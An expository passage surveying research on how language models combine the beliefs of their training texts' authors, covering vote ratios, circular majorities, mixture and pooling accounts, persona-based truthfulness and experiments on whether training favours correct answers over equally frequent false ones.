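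The models were of a type called T5, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a text as well as to continue it. To measure a model's belief that player 2 is taller than player 3, Betz and Richardson hid the relation between the two names and read off the probability that the model gave to "taller". They compared this probability with the vote ratio, which they define for a sentence *s* and *n* authors as:

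$$VR(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i, \qquad v_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if author } i \text{ can express } s\\ 0 & \text{if author } i \text{ can express the opposite}\\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If three of five authors think player 2 is taller, one thinks player 3 is, and one has no view, the vote ratio is (3 + 0 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7. The table shows the mean squared deviation of the models' probabilities from the vote ratios, grouped by how many authors in the society could express a view on the sentence.

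| Authors and what they could express | No author | Up to a third | One to two thirds | Over two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, all beliefs | 0.179 | 0.106 | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| 15, all beliefs | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 25, all beliefs | too few cases | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| 5, nearby players only | 0.197 | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.017 |
| 15, nearby players only | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.076 | 0.014 |
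| 25, nearby players only | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 0.010 |

When more than two thirds of the authors could express a view, the deviation was between 0.010 and 0.024. The square roots of these are 0.10 and 0.15, so a model facing a vote ratio of 0.6 might typically answer between 0.45 and 0.75. Betz and Richardson found the closest match in societies whose authors could only compare nearby players. They suggest this is because such authors have fewer different things to say and so repeat each one more often.

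However, the averages combine two kinds of sentence. All authors agree about players from the shared part of the ranking, so the vote ratio is 0 or 1 if they can all express the comparison. They may disagree about the other players. If 25 authors ranked two players independently and at random, the vote ratio would usually be within about 0.1 of 0.5, and a model that always answered 0.5 would have a mean squared deviation of 0.01 on such pairs, which equals the best figure in the table. The same model would have a mean squared deviation of 0.25 on the pairs that all authors agree about, so the trained models must have learned to distinguish agreed comparisons from disputed ones. It is harder to tell from the averages how accurately they reproduced a split of 60 to 40.

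In the left-hand column, no author can express a view, so the vote ratio is exactly 0.5 by definition. A deviation of 0.197 means that the models' typical probability was about 0.94 or 0.06, so they gave confident answers to questions that nobody in the society had written about.

Such confidence may be justified. If one author writes that A is taller than B, and another that B is taller than C, a model can infer that A is probably taller than C, even if no author has compared A with C. In the societies limited to nearby players, authors held many beliefs that they could not express but that followed from what they wrote. The vote ratio treats every comparison that no author wrote as a tie, but nothing in training pushes a model to do the same.

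Betz and Richardson measured how close a set of probabilities was to certainty by averaging (1 − 2*x*)² over each probability *x*. This is 0.04 for a probability of 0.6 and 0.64 for a probability of 0.9. By this measure, most of the models' probabilities were closer to certainty than the vote ratios were. The exceptions were models trained on many authors who disagreed strongly, whose probabilities were further from certainty. The comparison used a random sample of sentences, including some on which few or no authors could express a view, so some of the models' excess confidence may be inference from what the authors did write.

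Betz and Richardson describe their finding as "one author, one vote", and elsewhere as one vote for each training text. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two because all the authors in a society wrote the same amount. A test would need an author who wrote, for example, ten times as much as the others. That author would probably count for about ten, because the training loss gives every token the same weight.

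### How consistent authors produce a circular ranking

Even a perfect poll has a peculiarity that matters for anyone who reads a model's answers as a set of beliefs. Suppose three authors rank three bridges by length:

| Author | Longest | Middle | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Ash Bridge | Birch Bridge | Cedar Bridge |
| Beth | Birch Bridge | Cedar Bridge | Ash Bridge |
| Carl | Cedar Bridge | Ash Bridge | Birch Bridge |

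Each ranking is consistent on its own. Amir and Carl think Ash Bridge is longer than Birch Bridge, Amir and Beth think Birch is longer than Cedar, and Beth and Carl think Cedar is longer than Ash. By majority vote, then, Ash is longer than Birch, Birch is longer than Cedar, and Cedar is longer than Ash, which is impossible. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) describes it as a general feature of voting on connected statements one at a time, where the collective judgment can be inconsistent even if every individual judgment is consistent.

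A model that matched the vote ratios would give each of the three majority claims a probability of 2/3. If it answered the three questions separately with greedy decoding, its answers would form the circle every time. With sampling, all three answers would follow the majority with probability 8/27 and go against it with probability 1/27. Both outcomes are circular, so one set of answers in three would contradict itself.

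The three probabilities are consistent with each other. At most two of the three claims can be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2, and three times 2/3 is exactly 2. These probabilities describe an author picked at random from the three. The contradiction appears when someone converts each probability into a yes or no.

Betz and Richardson used a stricter test, based on fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees. For three sentences that cannot all be true, they required the two lowest probabilities to add up to no more than 1. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 pass, since 0.4 + 0.5 is 0.9. The three bridge claims fail, since 2/3 + 2/3 is 4/3. Their count of violations can therefore include coherent probabilities that would lead to a contradiction if one accepted every sentence more likely than not.

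Betz and Richardson applied the test to each society's vote ratios and to the model trained on its texts. Some models violated as many as one in five of these constraints. Models tended to violate more constraints when the vote ratios of their society did too, with a correlation of 0.54. Because they have no other explanation, they take this as a strong sign that the models' inconsistencies come from combining judgments sentence by sentence.

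A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation between models, and it has at least one possible explanation other than vote aggregation. Authors who disagree a lot produce more circular majorities, but their text is also harder to learn from, which could lead to more errors of every kind. Comparing individual triples would help to decide between the two explanations, because models that aggregate votes should fail on the same triples as their societies.

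In the second half of the experiment, Betz and Richardson had each model write short arguments starting from sentences it found probable, then trained it on its own output. In societies of 15 authors with high disagreement and limited expression, this reduced the violations from about 15 per cent of triples to under 4 per cent. Further training on texts from the original corpus brought no comparable improvement. This fits the idea that the models learned the inconsistencies from the corpus, since more of the same text would be unlikely to remove them.

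Betz and Richardson are cautious about applying their findings to models trained on human language. Their artificial language has no negation words, quantifiers or complex sentences. Their simulated players also have no true ranking, so the experiment cannot show whether a model comes closer to the truth than the authors it learned from. They offer their result as a possible explanation for inconsistencies in ordinary models and call for experiments to test it. In one of their own examples, from 2021, a model called XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. Few writers can have put Paris north of Warsaw, so a majority vote among authors is an unlikely source of that inconsistency.

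The experiment is also a limited test of the mixture account because Betz and Richardson asked about each sentence with no other text around it. The result could differ if a model wrote its claims about the three bridges one after another. Of the three authors, only Amir believes both that Ash is longer than Birch and that Birch is longer than Cedar. A model that had written both of these claims, and treated them as evidence of who was writing, would continue with Amir's view that Ash is longer than Cedar, so its claims would not form a circle.

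## Mixtures of author types and how a prompt selects among them

Betz and Richardson's test left out the text that normally comes before a sentence. On the mixture account, this text matters because it is evidence about who is writing.

### How the weights change

Assume that each text in the corpus comes from one author and that authors fall into types. Let *w*ₐ be the share of texts by authors of type *a*, and *P*ₐ(*x*) the probability that such an author writes the whole text *x*. The probability of *x* in the corpus as a whole is then:

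$$P(x) = \sum_a w_a\, P_a(x)$$

A weighted average of distributions like this one is a linear pool. To find the probability that token *y* comes after a text *t*, divide the probability of *t* followed by *y* by the probability of *t*:

$$P(y \mid t) = \frac{\sum_a w_a P_a(t)\, P_a(y \mid t)}{\sum_b w_b P_b(t)} = \sum_a P(a \mid t)\, P_a(y \mid t), \qquad P(a \mid t) = \frac{w_a P_a(t)}{\sum_b w_b P_b(t)}$$

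The sum over types has the same form as Kang and colleagues' formula. The last expression, Bayes' theorem, gives the weights in the sum. Each weight is the posterior probability of type *a*, the probability that an author of this type wrote *t*.

Suppose that in the bridge example local archivists write 40 per cent of the texts and give the year as 1934, while everyone else gives 1932. One in ten of the archivists' texts opens with "According to the municipal archive", compared with one in a hundred of the others. Out of 10,000 texts, 400 by archivists and 60 by other people then have this opening. Archivists therefore account for 400/460 of the texts that match a prompt with this opening, so the probability of 1934 rises from 0.40 to 0.87. The prompt changes the weight on each group of authors without changing what either group writes about the bridge.

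The calculation is easier with odds. The odds that an archivist is writing start at 2 to 3, and the opening multiplies them by ten, to 20 to 3. Each later phrase multiplies them by how many times as likely an archivist is to write it as the other writers are. If an archivist is three times as likely to write the next phrase, the odds become 20 to 1, and 1934 has a probability of 0.95. If the next phrase is instead a joke that the other writers are ten times as likely to make, the odds go back to 2 to 3.

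The linear pool averages the authors' probabilities for whole texts, which affects how it predicts each token. Suppose every text gives the opening date twice. The table compares the linear pool with a model that averages the same authors' probabilities but keeps the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 for every token.

| Dates in one generated text | Pool over whole texts | Fixed weights at every token |
|---|---|---|
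| 1932 both times | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1934 both times | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| One of each | 0 | 0.48 |

Both models sample the first date at random, giving 1932 a probability of 0.6. In the whole-text pool, that date then serves as evidence about the author, so the model repeats it, while the fixed-weight model gives conflicting dates in nearly half of its texts. Andreas points out that a model starts a text with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and that sampling adds information about the speaker token by token.

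An ideal mixture predicts a text almost as well as a predictor given the author's type in advance. Since *P*(*x*) is at least *w*ₐ*P*ₐ(*x*), the mixture's total log loss on an archivist's text of any length is at most ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, higher than that of a predictor given the archivist type. With *N* equally common types, the extra loss is at most ln *N* for the text, or (ln *N*)/*τ* per token over *τ* tokens. For a million types and 1,000 tokens, this bound is 0.014 nats per token. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports an error bound of the same form for one kind of mixture.

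### Adding distributions or multiplying them

Distributions can also combine by multiplication. A logarithmic pool raises each type's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and divides by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_a P_a(x)^{w_a}$$

This pool is undefined for the archivists as described, because each group gives the other's date a probability of zero, and a single zero rules out a date. To compare the two pools, suppose instead that both groups are a little unsure and both think 1933 is possible.

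| Year | Archivists (weight 0.4) | Others (weight 0.6) | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1933 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 1934 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The linear pool keeps both groups' favorite years and gives 1933 a probability of 0.19, as each group does. The logarithmic pool ranks 1933 first, although it is neither group's favorite, because it is the only year that neither group considers very unlikely.

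Training pushes a model toward the linear pool, because the corpus contains both the archivists' texts and the other people's, so their frequencies add. A trained network could still behave more like a logarithmic pool in places. Networks usually compute a score for each token and then exponentiate it, so if two parts of a network each add to a token's score, their effects on its probability multiply. A model that did this would give too much probability to compromises such as 1933.

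### Concepts and agents

People who describe language models as mixtures disagree about what the components are. The survey credits Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, with the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 ranks "Polish" highest. In their theory, each document has a hidden "concept" that governs which words tend to follow which. One concept is the short biography, where a name leads to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model that has learned to infer a document's concept can also infer one from a list of examples.

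The proof follows the same steps as the odds calculation for the bridge. After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one contains the factor exp(*n* · *r*), where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If *r* settles at a negative number, the factor shrinks towards zero. For instance, if a typical example is half as likely under the wrong concept, ten examples cut its relative weight by a factor of about a thousand.

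But prompts of this kind differ from ordinary documents. In a biography, "German" would be followed by an occupation, and hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues therefore assume that the information each example gives about the concept outweighs the error introduced by the unnatural transitions between examples. They also assume that the right concept is among those in the training distribution and that the model fits this distribution exactly.

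Small networks trained on an artificial corpus with this structure learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. When Xie and colleagues trained networks on a corpus without the hidden concepts, the networks largely lacked this ability, as the theory predicts. But larger networks learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same training loss. The theory doesn't explain this, since it deals only with the distribution the networks are trained to match.

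Most early work of this kind used toy data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same average over hidden concepts to large models. It also tries to fit into this framework activation steering, in which researchers directly alter a model's internal activations.

Andreas treats the components as agents with beliefs and goals. He tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. One type believes a set of statements *A*, another believes a different set *B*, and the third believes everything in both, even where they conflict. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, whose type is not labeled. He generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network to predict them.

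The network then wrote articles, of which 31 per cent were consistent with the first type of author, 33 per cent with the second, and 36 per cent only with the third, so it had kept the types separate. A simple classifier could identify the author's type in new articles with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for articles by the first type, 89 per cent of the output was of that type. He concludes that it makes no sense to ask what such a network believes as a whole, because beliefs belong only to the authors that it models in a given context.

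The encyclopedia was deliberately built from three sharply different types of author, so it shows that a network can recover the components of a mixture where they exist. Andreas also cites evidence from ordinary text. TruthfulQA is a set of questions for which the most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, the model he discusses answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 per cent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 per cent. Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions, and a model that combined author types in fixed proportions would have given the same answers under all three prompts.

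### Truthful writers as a type

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* tests the hypothesis that truthful writers resemble each other. It uses Alpaca, a model already trained on instructions, so the results are not about a base model. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from Alpaca's internal activations whether its answer to a TruthfulQA question would be truthful. Before Alpaca had written any of the answer, the classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65 per cent, which was better than chance. These activations reflect only the question, so the researchers think the classifier probably relies on the question's style or a false assumption in it.

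They then trained Alpaca further on some of the questions and tested it on 164 others that shared no facts with them. They used TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two collections of ordinary questions, as a control.

| Further training | Truthful on TruthfulQA, rated by a model | Truthful on TruthfulQA, rated by people | Truthful on other misconceptions, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
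| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

The improvement on TruthfulQA is large, and learning to answer questions in general does not explain it, since the control sets brought no improvement. Putting twenty examples in the prompt, with no further training, also made the answers substantially more truthful, although ten examples did not. We would expect this if the examples shifted weight towards a truthful type of author.

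However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and the researchers note that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may simply have learned to reject the premise. The last column, from a separate set of 83 questions, partly supports this suspicion. The margin of error there is about ten points either way, so the rise from 54 to 59 per cent could be chance, but the fall to 31 per cent is less likely to be. It may be easier to move a model towards writers who repeat misconceptions than to make it truthful on every subject.

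An experiment with arithmetic avoids the problem of trick questions. The researchers invented operators that each had a true and a false meaning, so applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under one meaning and 1 under the other. They trained small networks on equations labelled with the name of the agent who wrote them. In one version of the data, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other version, each agent was truthful about some operators and not about others.

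Both versions included an agent, G, who was truthful about three operators and never used the fourth. In the version with a truthful group, the network continued G's record with mostly true answers for the fourth operator. In the other version, it continued the record with false answers, because the agent most like G on the first three operators used the false meaning of the fourth. The network generalised from similar agents in both cases, which produced true answers only where agents who were truthful about one operator tended to be truthful about the others.

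In a further test, classifiers used the network's activations just before the answer to recover the true result 92 to 100 per cent of the time and the false result 79 to 96 per cent, whichever kind of agent was writing. They did much worse with an unrelated operator. Apparently the network computes both answers and then selects one. This resembles the linear pool, which separates what each type would write from how likely each type is. But every equation began with the agent's name, so this network never had to infer from style who was writing.

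### Many mixtures give the same predictions

Any distribution can be written as a mixture in countless ways. The components could range from individual texts in the corpus, each weighted by its frequency, to a single component that covers everything. Saying that a model is a mixture therefore rules out nothing until we specify the components.

The bridge example has the same problem, because the texts can be divided by how they begin instead of by whether an archivist wrote them. Texts with the archive opening make up 4.6 per cent of the total, and 87 per cent of them give 1934. Of the other 95.4 per cent, about 38 per cent give 1934. A mixture of these two groups gives every combination of opening and date exactly the same probability as the mixture of archivists and others, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.87 can't show which mixture a model has learned.

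A single type of author would also explain the result, if these writers usually give 1934 when they cite the archive and 1932 when they don't. The component's prediction then changes with the prompt while its weight stays at 1. In the formula, both the weight and the prediction may depend on the text so far, and the output shows only their combined effect.

A defender of the account can specify the components in advance and test whether they carry over to new subjects. Suppose the same archivists disagree with other people about the age of the town hall, and no text about the town hall mentions the archive. When a prompt begins with the archive opening, a model that had learned "archivist" as a type would favor the archivists' date for the town hall, while one that had learned only how texts about the bridge tend to continue would not. The TruthfulQA and arithmetic experiments are tests of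 this kind because they measured behavior on questions or operators that were absent from the relevant training.

Another way is to make claims about the network itself, such as Andreas's claim that a model's internal estimate of the author affects what it writes next. Setting the encyclopedia network's internal state directly tests this claim, and a model that only reproduced the right frequencies could fail the test. Andreas is cautious about how often real models would pass. He warns that learning hidden variables without labels often converges on the wrong ones, partly because several choices fit the data equally well.

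### People, styles and moods

The components that a network finds may represent moods that any writer might be in, rather than people. In one experiment that Andreas describes, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews by a great many people, without their star ratings. A single unit tracked whether a review was favorable. It predicted whether a rating was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value made the generated reviews positive or negative.

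Xie and colleagues' concepts are closer to genres than to people. The survey mentions another proposal that treats in-context learning as a form of topic modelling. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of what models memorise, lists writing styles and facts as separate kinds of information. If models store them separately, they could combine a style with an opinion that nobody has expressed in that style. A model that had learned ten styles and ten opinions could then imitate a hundred types of author without having seen them all.

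Writing a prompt in an archivist's tone makes the model more likely to answer 1934 only if archivists in the corpus give that date more often than other writers do. Similarly, a prompt in a scholarly style should improve a model's answers only on subjects where scholarly writers are right more often than others.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers, each with a consistent style. They gave six widely used models three reviews by one reviewer at a time, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review in the same style about a different kind of product. A program that measures the distance between writing styles judged whether the same person could have written the new review.

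Gemini 3 Pro passed in 32.5 per cent of cases, Claude Opus in 2.5 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5 per cent, while GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. Much of Gemini's success came from copying. Under the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the examples, whereas the human reviewers repeated only 58 sentences between two sets of their own reviews. Gemini copied nearly as much when the other prompt included an instruction not to. Each model also had its own habits, and a classifier using only word counts could tell the six models and the human reviewers apart with 87 per cent accuracy.

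The models seem to have come closer to reproducing the nearest broad type of reviewer than the individual, as a mixture of broad types would. These reviewers are not famous, and if each were a component of the mixture, 2,100 words should have been more than enough to identify the right one. Gupta and Ishihara suggest that some models may also have failed at the general conventions of product reviews, apart from anyone's personal style. All six models had been post-trained, which Kang and colleagues found makes models adapt less to different speakers. The results are a good reason not to use a chat assistant as a stand-in for a particular person, but they are weak evidence about the components of a base model.

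### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

The linear pool gives an ideal predictor's probabilities, but not how hard they are to compute. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that computing them can take more ability than the text's author had. His examples include a web page listing products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone can write the line "2021027, 1009, 2003" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. To predict the line from left to right, a language model has to factor 2,021,027. For large primes, this is so hard that Yudkowsky does not expect a language model to manage it.

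*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also gives examples closer to ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting it perfectly would require working out the outcome beforehand. A writer may spend days on a passage that the network has to predict with a fixed number of steps for each token. People can make up nonsense words without effort, but predicting a given person's next one requires knowing that person very well.

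Yudkowsky thinks that working out exactly who is writing may be harder than continuing the text once the author is known. The formula represents this step as the posterior weight *P*(*a* | *t*), which is easy to calculate for two types of author and one opening phrase but could take much more skill than the continuation when there are millions of possible authors. This counts against picturing a model as a collection of ready-made imitations with a simple switch between them, but not against using the linear pool to describe the probabilities that training aims at.

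Commenters on the post objected to drawing conclusions about the trained network from its training task. One accepted that the task is prediction but denied that this settles whether GPTs themselves are "predictors", "imitators" or "simulators". Another questioned Yudkowsky's claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human", because comparing the difficulty of two tasks requires a standard of performance for each. Predicting text almost perfectly is harder than living as an ordinary person, but living as well as possible could also take more than human ability. Yudkowsky endorsed the modest reading that prediction, like practically all tasks, leaves room for improvement beyond human ability.

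The pseudonymous writer janus calls any model trained with a predictive loss on data such as text a "simulator". A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* quotes janus's explanation that repeated sampling from such a model can simulate a process that follows the probabilities the model has learned. The commenter thinks people disagree because they use "GPT" for two different things, only one of which is a simulator. One way to reconcile the two views is to use "predictor" for the network, which outputs probabilities, and "simulation" for the text produced by repeatedly sampling from them. The characters in that text can then have beliefs and aims that the network as a whole lacks.

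Yudkowsky also distinguishes between making an error and predicting one. An actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes can play them convincingly without being prone to those mistakes herself. A model can predict better without giving better answers, since an unsharpened mixture cannot outperform its best author. Suppose the bridge really opened in 1932, and a model could work this out from other documents. After a passage that only an archivist would write, an ideal predictor would still continue with 1934, because that is the date the archivist would give.

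## Whether training favours correct answers over equally frequent false ones

Suppose fifty authors date the bridge to 1932, which is correct, fifty date it to 1934, and nothing before the date hints at who is writing. Under both the poll account and a mixture, each year gets a probability of 0.5, which is also where the training loss is lowest. If a trained model still gives 1932 a higher probability, something other than frequency must affect what it learns. The loss does little to prevent a slight preference, because it is nearly flat around its minimum.

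Krestnikov tested this by pairing a correct solution with a wrong one for each of 5,000 mathematical problems. For 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, for example, the correct answer is 2*x* + 15 and the wrong one might be 2*x* + 11. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*.

### Why pairwise comparisons exaggerate the preference

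Researchers usually test for a preference for correct answers by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Suppose fifty authors give the correct year of an event, 1932, and fifty others give ten different wrong years, with five authors for each. A model that copies these frequencies gives 1932 a probability of 0.5 and each wrong year 0.05. The correct year is then ten times as probable as the wrong year in every comparison, even though the wrong years together also have a probability of 0.5.

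This can happen in Krestnikov's corpus too, although each problem there has only one wrong solution. A model that has not memorised which error goes with which problem will spread its probability over all the errors that seem possible. The program that made the random errors could produce 12 different ones for the average problem. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all of them:

$$\text{share of the correct solution} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{error}_i)}$$

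A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, however many errors are possible.

The result can depend on the measure used. In one experiment with the smallest models, the wrong solutions followed either a single false rule or one of two false rules picked at random. With the second rule added, the correct solution won 79 per cent of pairwise comparisons, up from 47 per cent, but its share of the probability stayed at 48 per cent.

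In the first version of his preprint, Krestnikov took the pairwise result as evidence for an explanation based on compression. Correct solutions follow a compact set of rules, while a model has to store random errors one by one, so he expected training to favour whichever set of answers takes less information to describe. He also tested false rules that used a table of 1 to 64 numbers. In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent as the table grew, which seemed to confirm the theory. But its share against every error that the rule could have produced fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that models prefer answers with shorter descriptions and now treats compression only as a possible interpretation.

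### Random errors

The table gives the main results, averaged over four training runs per model size. The last column includes only problems whose correct and wrong solutions have the same length.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise wins | Random errors: share | One false rule: share | One false rule: share, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
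| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Models of every size seem to prefer correct solutions to random errors on the pairwise measure, but only the largest do on the full measure. Small models give a lot of probability to wrong solutions even after training on a corpus that has none, so their low shares on the full measure do not mean that they preferred errors. The same weakness could also hide a slight preference for correct solutions.

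Krestnikov found a similar preference in a second corpus, where each problem had either a correct or a wrong solution but not both. The correct solution's share was 57.6 per cent at 12 million parameters and 59.4 per cent at 86 million. He then trained models of a newer design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems absent from their training data. The correct solution's share was between 54.5 and 56.8 per cent, with no clear trend as size increased. A model of the older design with 413 million parameters reached only 51.2 per cent, so the effect may depend partly on the model's design.

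The preference for correct answers persisted when errors outnumbered correct solutions. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million parameters on corpora with one, two or four random errors per problem, using two training runs for each.

| Errors per correct solution | Share if the model matches frequencies | Measured share | Measured share, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
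| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

With four errors per problem, the model still gave 63.9 per cent of its probability to wrong solutions. But if that were split evenly among the four errors, each would get about 16 per cent, less than half the correct solution's 36.1 per cent.

Greedy decoding can look more truthful than the probabilities behind it, partly because, when errors are scattered, the correct solution can be the most probable one without holding most of the probability. Krestnikov had models solve 500 test problems greedily and checked their answers by computer. At 12 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 46.7 per cent, while those trained on one false rule solved 31.7 per cent. Yet the table of shares shows no preference for correct solutions at this size.

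At 86 million parameters the two figures were 52.8 and 35.5 per cent. None of the models trained on random errors at this size solved any multi-step arithmetic problems. On the other three types of problem, the models trained on a false rule were right 38 to 57 per cent of the time, roughly what choosing between the two solutions at random would give.

### Errors that follow a rule

Against a consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was slightly below 50 per cent at every model size. Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall to length. The false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, and a shorter string tends to be more probable because its probability is the product of fewer token probabilities. With solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. In the larger models they were between 49.3 and 50.7 per cent, within 0.7 percentage points of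 the 50 per cent that frequency matching predicts.

The smallest models favoured a consistent error when it was more common than the truth. When 60 per cent of the solutions used the false rule, the false solution won 72 per cent of pairwise comparisons, and at 80 per cent it won 90 per cent. The comparison is fair because the false rule allows only one wrong solution per problem.

Krestnikov also tried ordinary text, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In half of the training text, he replaced names according to a fixed list, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models favored the original version of a new paragraph in only 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of cases. When he replaced names at random instead, they favored the original in about 70 per cent of cases. This is not evidence of a preference for the truth, because a typical paragraph had eight names, each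 with many possible replacements, and a model that only matched frequencies would have favored the original nearly every time.

Consistency does not fully explain the difference. One false rule added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. Against this error, the correct solution received 55.6 per cent of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. Perhaps the correct steps elsewhere in the text showed the model how multiplication normally works, which made the false step easier to detect.

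A further experiment varied how predictable the errors were. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong solutions. When the corpus used one at random, the correct solution's share was 54.5 to 56.8 per cent, as above. When a single digit in the problem determined which error appeared, the share fell to 43.1 to 44.7 per cent. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was 47.6 to 49.2 per cent.

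The fall below 50 per cent does not prove that models came to prefer the errors. When the model with 474 million parameters compared the correct solution with the error that the digit selected, the correct one still had 65.1 per cent of their combined probability, and the model may simply have been less sure of the arithmetic. But correct solutions lost the advantage they had over random errors once a model could learn to predict the errors. That advantage therefore seems to have come from being predictable, which in mathematics usually goes with being true.

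These results come from a single-author preprint, and nearly all of them concern artificial mathematics problems. They show that a model can assign unequal probabilities to equally frequent answers, but the departure from equality is modest, about 5 to 9 percentage points in the models that show it.

### Style and source

Krestnikov kept the style of correct and wrong solutions the same. But in real corpora, competing claims often come from different kinds of text, and a model might learn more from some kinds than from others.

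In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the two sets disagreed about every fact. The researchers trained an already pretrained LLaMA-2-7B on these biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the competing facts.

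Facts from newspaper-style biographies were more probable than facts from novel-style ones in 63.9 per cent of cases, and more probable than facts from social media posts in 60.7 per cent. Facts from newspapers and scientific reports were almost equally likely to be preferred, at 50.3 per cent. Facts from correctly spelled text were more probable than facts from text with spelling mistakes in 59.5 per cent of cases. The preference for newspapers over novels held even when the test statements were written like a novel, so it did not come from a match between the styles of training and test. These figures show how often one version was more probable but not by how much, so a model that always gave the newspaper's version a probability of 51 per cent would score 100 per cent.

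Li and colleagues suggest that models learn which features mark texts that tend to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that contradicted each other. For some people, neutral biographies supported the first group up to nine times as often as the second. For the rest, the corpus contained only one biography from each group. The model came to favor the first group's claims about these people too, although the competing claims were equally frequent. The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the researchers gave both equal support, and reversed when they gave novels nine times as much.

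In this account, frequency still matters indirectly, because a claim gains probability when its source has agreed with most other texts on other subjects. This favours true claims only if the majority is usually right. Li and colleagues used further training on invented biographies in their experiment, and did not test whether the preferences arise in this way during pretraining.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) used random strings with no prior meaning as cues. The researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about them. The training text also contained definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "qwerty" is a tag and "xyz" an alias. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions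 with another tag never did.

The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the two tags, but with no questions or answers. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changes how much the model learns from later text. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the difference, and the training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition.

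The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It grew with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. It also depended on details such as word order, and disappeared when the alias came after the person's name. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, which is hard to explain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data, so it is uncertain how much the effect matters in a real corpus. They warn that it could favour false claims if conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings appear to support each other.

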